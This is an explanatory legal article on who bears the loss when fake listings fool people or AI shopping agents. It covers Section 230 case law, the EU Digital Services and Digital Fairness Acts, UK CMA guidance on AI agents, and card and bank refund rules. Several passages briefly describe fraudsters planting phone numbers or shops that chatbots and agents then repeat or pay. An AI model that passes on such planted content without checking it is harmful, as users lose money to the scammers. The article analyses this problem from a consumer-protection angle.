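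### Why locksmiths lost their case against Google

The tenant might prefer to sue the platform, since Google is easy to find and can pay. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would be an obstacle, because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

The main ruling on fake locksmiths is the D.C. Circuit's *Marshall’s Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019). Fourteen locksmith companies alleged that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo knowingly flooded their search results with scam locksmiths so that honest firms would have to buy advertisements. A lower court dismissed the lawsuit before hearing evidence, so the appeals judges assumed the allegations were true and asked only whether the law allowed the claims to proceed.

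By then the two sides disagreed only about whether the information came from somebody else. The plaintiffs complained about three kinds of content.

The claims about the scam locksmiths' own websites were easy to decide. The plaintiffs conceded that search engines are allowed to republish other people's falsehoods, but stressed that these search engines knew the sites were fake. The court held that this knowledge made no difference.

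Protecting the map pins required more argument. Some scam sites gave an exact street address, and the judges saw no real difference between displaying it as text and displaying it on a map. Other sites gave only an area, such as greater Washington, and a local phone code, and the search engines allegedly put a pin at an arbitrary spot inside that area. The court protected these pins too, because the scammer's information still limited where the pin could go and the software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. The judges took the plaintiffs' complaint that scammers "tricked Google" as an acknowledgement that the software was neutral.

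The plaintiffs also accused the search engines of making up content. They lost this point on procedural grounds, because they had abandoned one such allegation on appeal and left another out of their complaint. But the judges firmly rejected the search engines' suggestion that they would be immune even if they invented locksmiths' addresses.

Goldman (2019), in *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion*, suggested that this might be the court's most favourable Section 230 ruling yet for defendants. The plaintiffs were competitors of the scammers, but the immunity covers claims of all kinds, so a cheated customer would probably fare no better. The reasoning does not depend on who reads the listing, so Google should have the same protection when an agent reads it.

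Platforms have less legal protection in Europe than in the United States. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content can lose its immunity if it knows the content is illegal and doesn't act quickly. A locksmith in Paris who sends Google a detailed report about a fake listing could therefore expose the company to liability, which the same report would not do in Washington.

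### Rules on identifying traders

The Digital Services Act also requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade register entry before the trader can sell, and to make reasonable efforts to check them. That would catch many fake locksmith listings, but the duty applies only to platforms where consumers can conclude contracts with traders. A map that displays a phone number probably doesn't count, because the customer makes the contract on the phone. That argument gets weaker as maps add their own booking and ordering features.

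A narrower US law, the INFORM Consumers Act, covers marketplace sellers of new physical goods who make at least 200 sales, totaling at least $5,000, within 12 months. It doesn't cover locksmiths, who sell a service, or cloned shops, which run on their own websites.

The Digital Services Act covers AI agents themselves only if they count as "intermediary services", which is unclear. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission is assessing the question, and Italy's communications and competition authorities already disagree about it.

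Britain has put more pressure on platforms over reviews than over listings. Its 2024 act requires platforms to take reasonable steps against fake reviews. In January 2025 Google promised the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, that it would put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that use fake reviews to boost their ratings.

### Whether an AI answer is the provider's own

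Besides displaying listings, an AI assistant may choose one locksmith out of ten and explain the choice in text it generates itself. If that counts as the provider's own conduct, Section 230 does not protect the provider from liability for it in the US, and consumer law elsewhere applies to the provider directly.

The locksmith ruling can support either side. In a footnote, the judges declined to say that Section 230 protects everything a service derives from other people's information. They protected the pins because the pins closely matched the source information and a neutral process produced them.

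A planted airline number repeated by a chatbot is much like the map pin. The fraudster supplied the number, and by the court's logic, the fact that he tricked the model shows that the model was neutral. When Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of Stüssy, it may have added a claim of its own, depending on how the website's operator described the site. The judges said a search engine that invented a locksmith's address would not be immune, and a chatbot that makes up a web address for a brand is similar.

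Recommending one vendor is probably the hardest case. The provider can argue for immunity on the ground that its software only summarised what others wrote, but that argument is weaker when the model itself judges which vendor is best. Google could work out roughly where to put the pin from the scammer's address, whereas nothing on a locksmith's website shows that he is the best of ten.

Courts have mostly dealt with AI answers in defamation cases, and the results conflict. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warns users about errors and the journalist who got the answer didn't believe it. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group's funding, and treated the claim as xAI's own. A tenant who lost money by relying on an AI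 recommendation has a better case than the radio host on one point, because the tenant believed the answer and the journalist didn't.

Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. The law firm Cooley (2026) interprets this as making the business that deploys the agent responsible, rather than the model's developer. With a product like Muse, one company both develops the model and deploys the agent.

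Most of the CMA's examples involve businesses that use agents to serve their own customers, but one, a comparison service that uses AI to find the cheapest deals, is close to a shopping agent. The CMA expects the service to give accurate results and to disclose clearly how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results, and any links with suppliers. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

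This guidance would cover a provider that misleads its users. It is less clear whether a provider breaks the law when a fraudster fools a carefully tested agent. The CMA expects businesses to train and monitor their agents and fix problems quickly, which sounds more like a duty of care than a guarantee. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published the same day, asks whether current protections are fit for purpose.

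Providers could also draw on a case about access to websites. In August 2026 a US appeals court set aside an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the judges held, on the record before them, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's computers under US anti-hacking law. The ruling doesn't make the user responsible for a bad purchase, but a provider could argue that if the agent's visit to a shop is legally the user's, the purchase is too. However, a human estate agent who visits a house on a client's behalf is still responsible for giving careless advice about it.

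A better argument against making providers pay is that they would avoid small firms. A provider that owes the tenant $290 whenever its agent picks a fake locksmith has a reason to recommend only large companies with long records. But the provider can prevent the loss more cheaply than anyone else. A one-sentence warning prevented most of the deception in ScamWorld, and no tenant can run tests like that herself. A guarantee also needn't cost much. If one booking in 1,000 went to a fake locksmith and cost $290, the provider would pay an average of 29 cents a booking.

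Busch thinks that leaving the question open is also harmful. Existing EU rules barely cover how to divide a loss between the consumer, the provider and the trader. Without clear rules, consumers have little reason to trust agents and providers have little incentive to offer them. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, won't help much. They treat software as a product, but they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not money lost on a bad purchase.

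### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. Two of its articles deal with software that makes contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500, users would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. They could change their choice at any time and would keep their consumer rights even if they let the software act alone.

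Before the user confirms a contract, the agent must show her the key information. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that this includes the price and the trader's identity. The tenant would therefore see the false name and the $130.

Under the strictest rule, an agent must disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest with the merchant, and ask for confirmation, even if the user chose full autonomy. This would make an agent pause before buying from a sponsored result, like the one that led to the fake ALDI shop, but the pause helps only if the user then notices something wrong. A provider that takes no commission could let its agent pay the same shop without asking.

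These descriptions of the proposal include no requirement for an agent to check that a trader exists, or for its provider to repay a customer whom the trader cheats. The articles are about concluding contracts, so they probably don't cover an agent that only recommends locksmiths or collects quotes, although a fake listing enters the process at that stage.

The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. In its introduction to the expert comments in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the Science Media Center Germany cites a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

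The AI AGENT Act, a US bill from July 2026, would make large platforms admit authorised agents on the same terms as human users, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). That might let more agents see what a platform shows its customers about a vendor, but access alone doesn't settle who pays for a bad choice.

### Getting money back from a bank or card company

For most victims, a refund from the payment firm is more realistic than a lawsuit. Their right to a refund depends on the country, how they paid and, above all, whether they authorised the payment. The table excludes customers who were grossly negligent.

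| How she paid | If she never authorised the payment | If she authorised it but the seller lied |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | She loses at most $50 | She can dispute a charge for something not delivered as agreed |
| US bank transfer | She loses at most $50 if she reports it promptly | No general federal right to a refund |
| UK credit card | She loses at most £35 | The card company shares the seller's liability for items priced over £100 and up to £30,000 |
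| UK bank transfer | She loses at most £35 | The bank refunds fraud up to £85,000, minus up to £100 |
| EU card or transfer | She loses at most €50 | No general right under EU payment law, though the card networks' own rules may help |

Nearly all these frauds belong in the last column. Marcia Hannon authorised the charge by signing a form, thinking it would pay for new airline tickets. A tenant who approves a payment to a fake shop has also authorised it, and a signed record like the one AP2 creates makes this easy to prove. The same record would help the tenant against the locksmith, because it shows that she agreed to pay $130.

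Authorisation is harder to judge when an agent exceeds its instructions. US credit card law calls a payment unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Lawmakers had in mind a thief or a relative using the card. If an agent pays $450 when its user allowed $130, the bank can argue that she gave the agent her card and benefited because her door is now open. The law firm Freshfields notes that contracts that go beyond the user's consent may lead to disputes over their validity, which gives some traders a reason to keep agents out.

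How much of the same loss a customer can recover depends heavily on the country. Suppose the locksmith's prices were in pounds, and a British tenant paid the £450 by credit card. She could claim the £320 from her card company without finding the locksmith, as long as she could prove the quote. If she paid by bank transfer, her bank would probably treat it as a civil dispute about price and refuse to refund her, because its duty to refund covers fraud and the locksmith did open the door. An American can also pursue her complaint about the locksmith against her credit card company, but only if the purchase was over $50 and made in her home state or within 100 miles of home, and only up to the amount she hasn't yet paid off. A customer who pays cash has no such protection in either country.

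The results are almost reversed for the cloned shop. A £40 lamp is too cheap for the British credit card rule, so the buyer depends on the card network's voluntary chargeback scheme. If she paid by bank transfer, the loss clearly counts as fraud, but her bank may deduct up to £100 from any refund, which could leave her with nothing. American credit card law gives her a right to dispute the charge because the lamp never arrived.

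Britain's refund rule for bank transfers also raises the earlier problem about software, because it protects customers whom a fraudster deceives into paying. If the agent chose the shop and sent the money by itself, the fraudster deceived the agent, not the customer, and a bank might argue that the rule doesn't apply. That argument would be unattractive, but the rule doesn't plainly exclude it.

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules that would make banks refund customers who paid a fraudster posing as their own bank. Platforms would have to compensate the bank if they left fraudulent content online after learning of it, which would give them a direct financial reason to remove fake phone numbers for banks. Customers wouldn't have the same right to a refund when the fraudster poses as an airline or a locksmith.

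### How often enforcement reaches the fraudster

No regulator appears to publish the share of fake-listing operators it catches, but it is probably tiny. Google removed over 13 million fake profiles in 2025. That would mean about 870 operators if each had 15,000 profiles, as Premium Home Service allegedly did, or about 37,000 if each had 350, the number in Google's case against Hu. The publicly known court cases concern a handful of operators.

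Those cases also concern unusually large operations. A regulator with limited staff achieves more by suing a firm with thousands of listings than by pursuing a single trader, and big brokers leave records and have bank accounts. The EU's plans for stronger enforcement also focus on large cases. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but only for widespread infringements that affect much of the Union, so local authorities would still handle a gang that overcharges people in one city.

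Penalties based on turnover do little to deter a small operator, so the British act also allows fines of up to £300,000 when that is more than 10% of turnover. Even a £300,000 fine deters an operator who makes £40,000 a year from overcharging only if he thinks his chance of paying it in a given year is above about 13%. He can also close the company and leave the fine unpaid.

The tenant could sue him in a small claims court, where $320 is a normal sum and she doesn't need a lawyer. She would need his real name and an address where he can be served with the papers. If she paid by card, the payment may lead her to the business behind the merchant account. Otherwise she has only a false name, an address where nobody has heard of him, and a phone number that he can replace in a few minutes.
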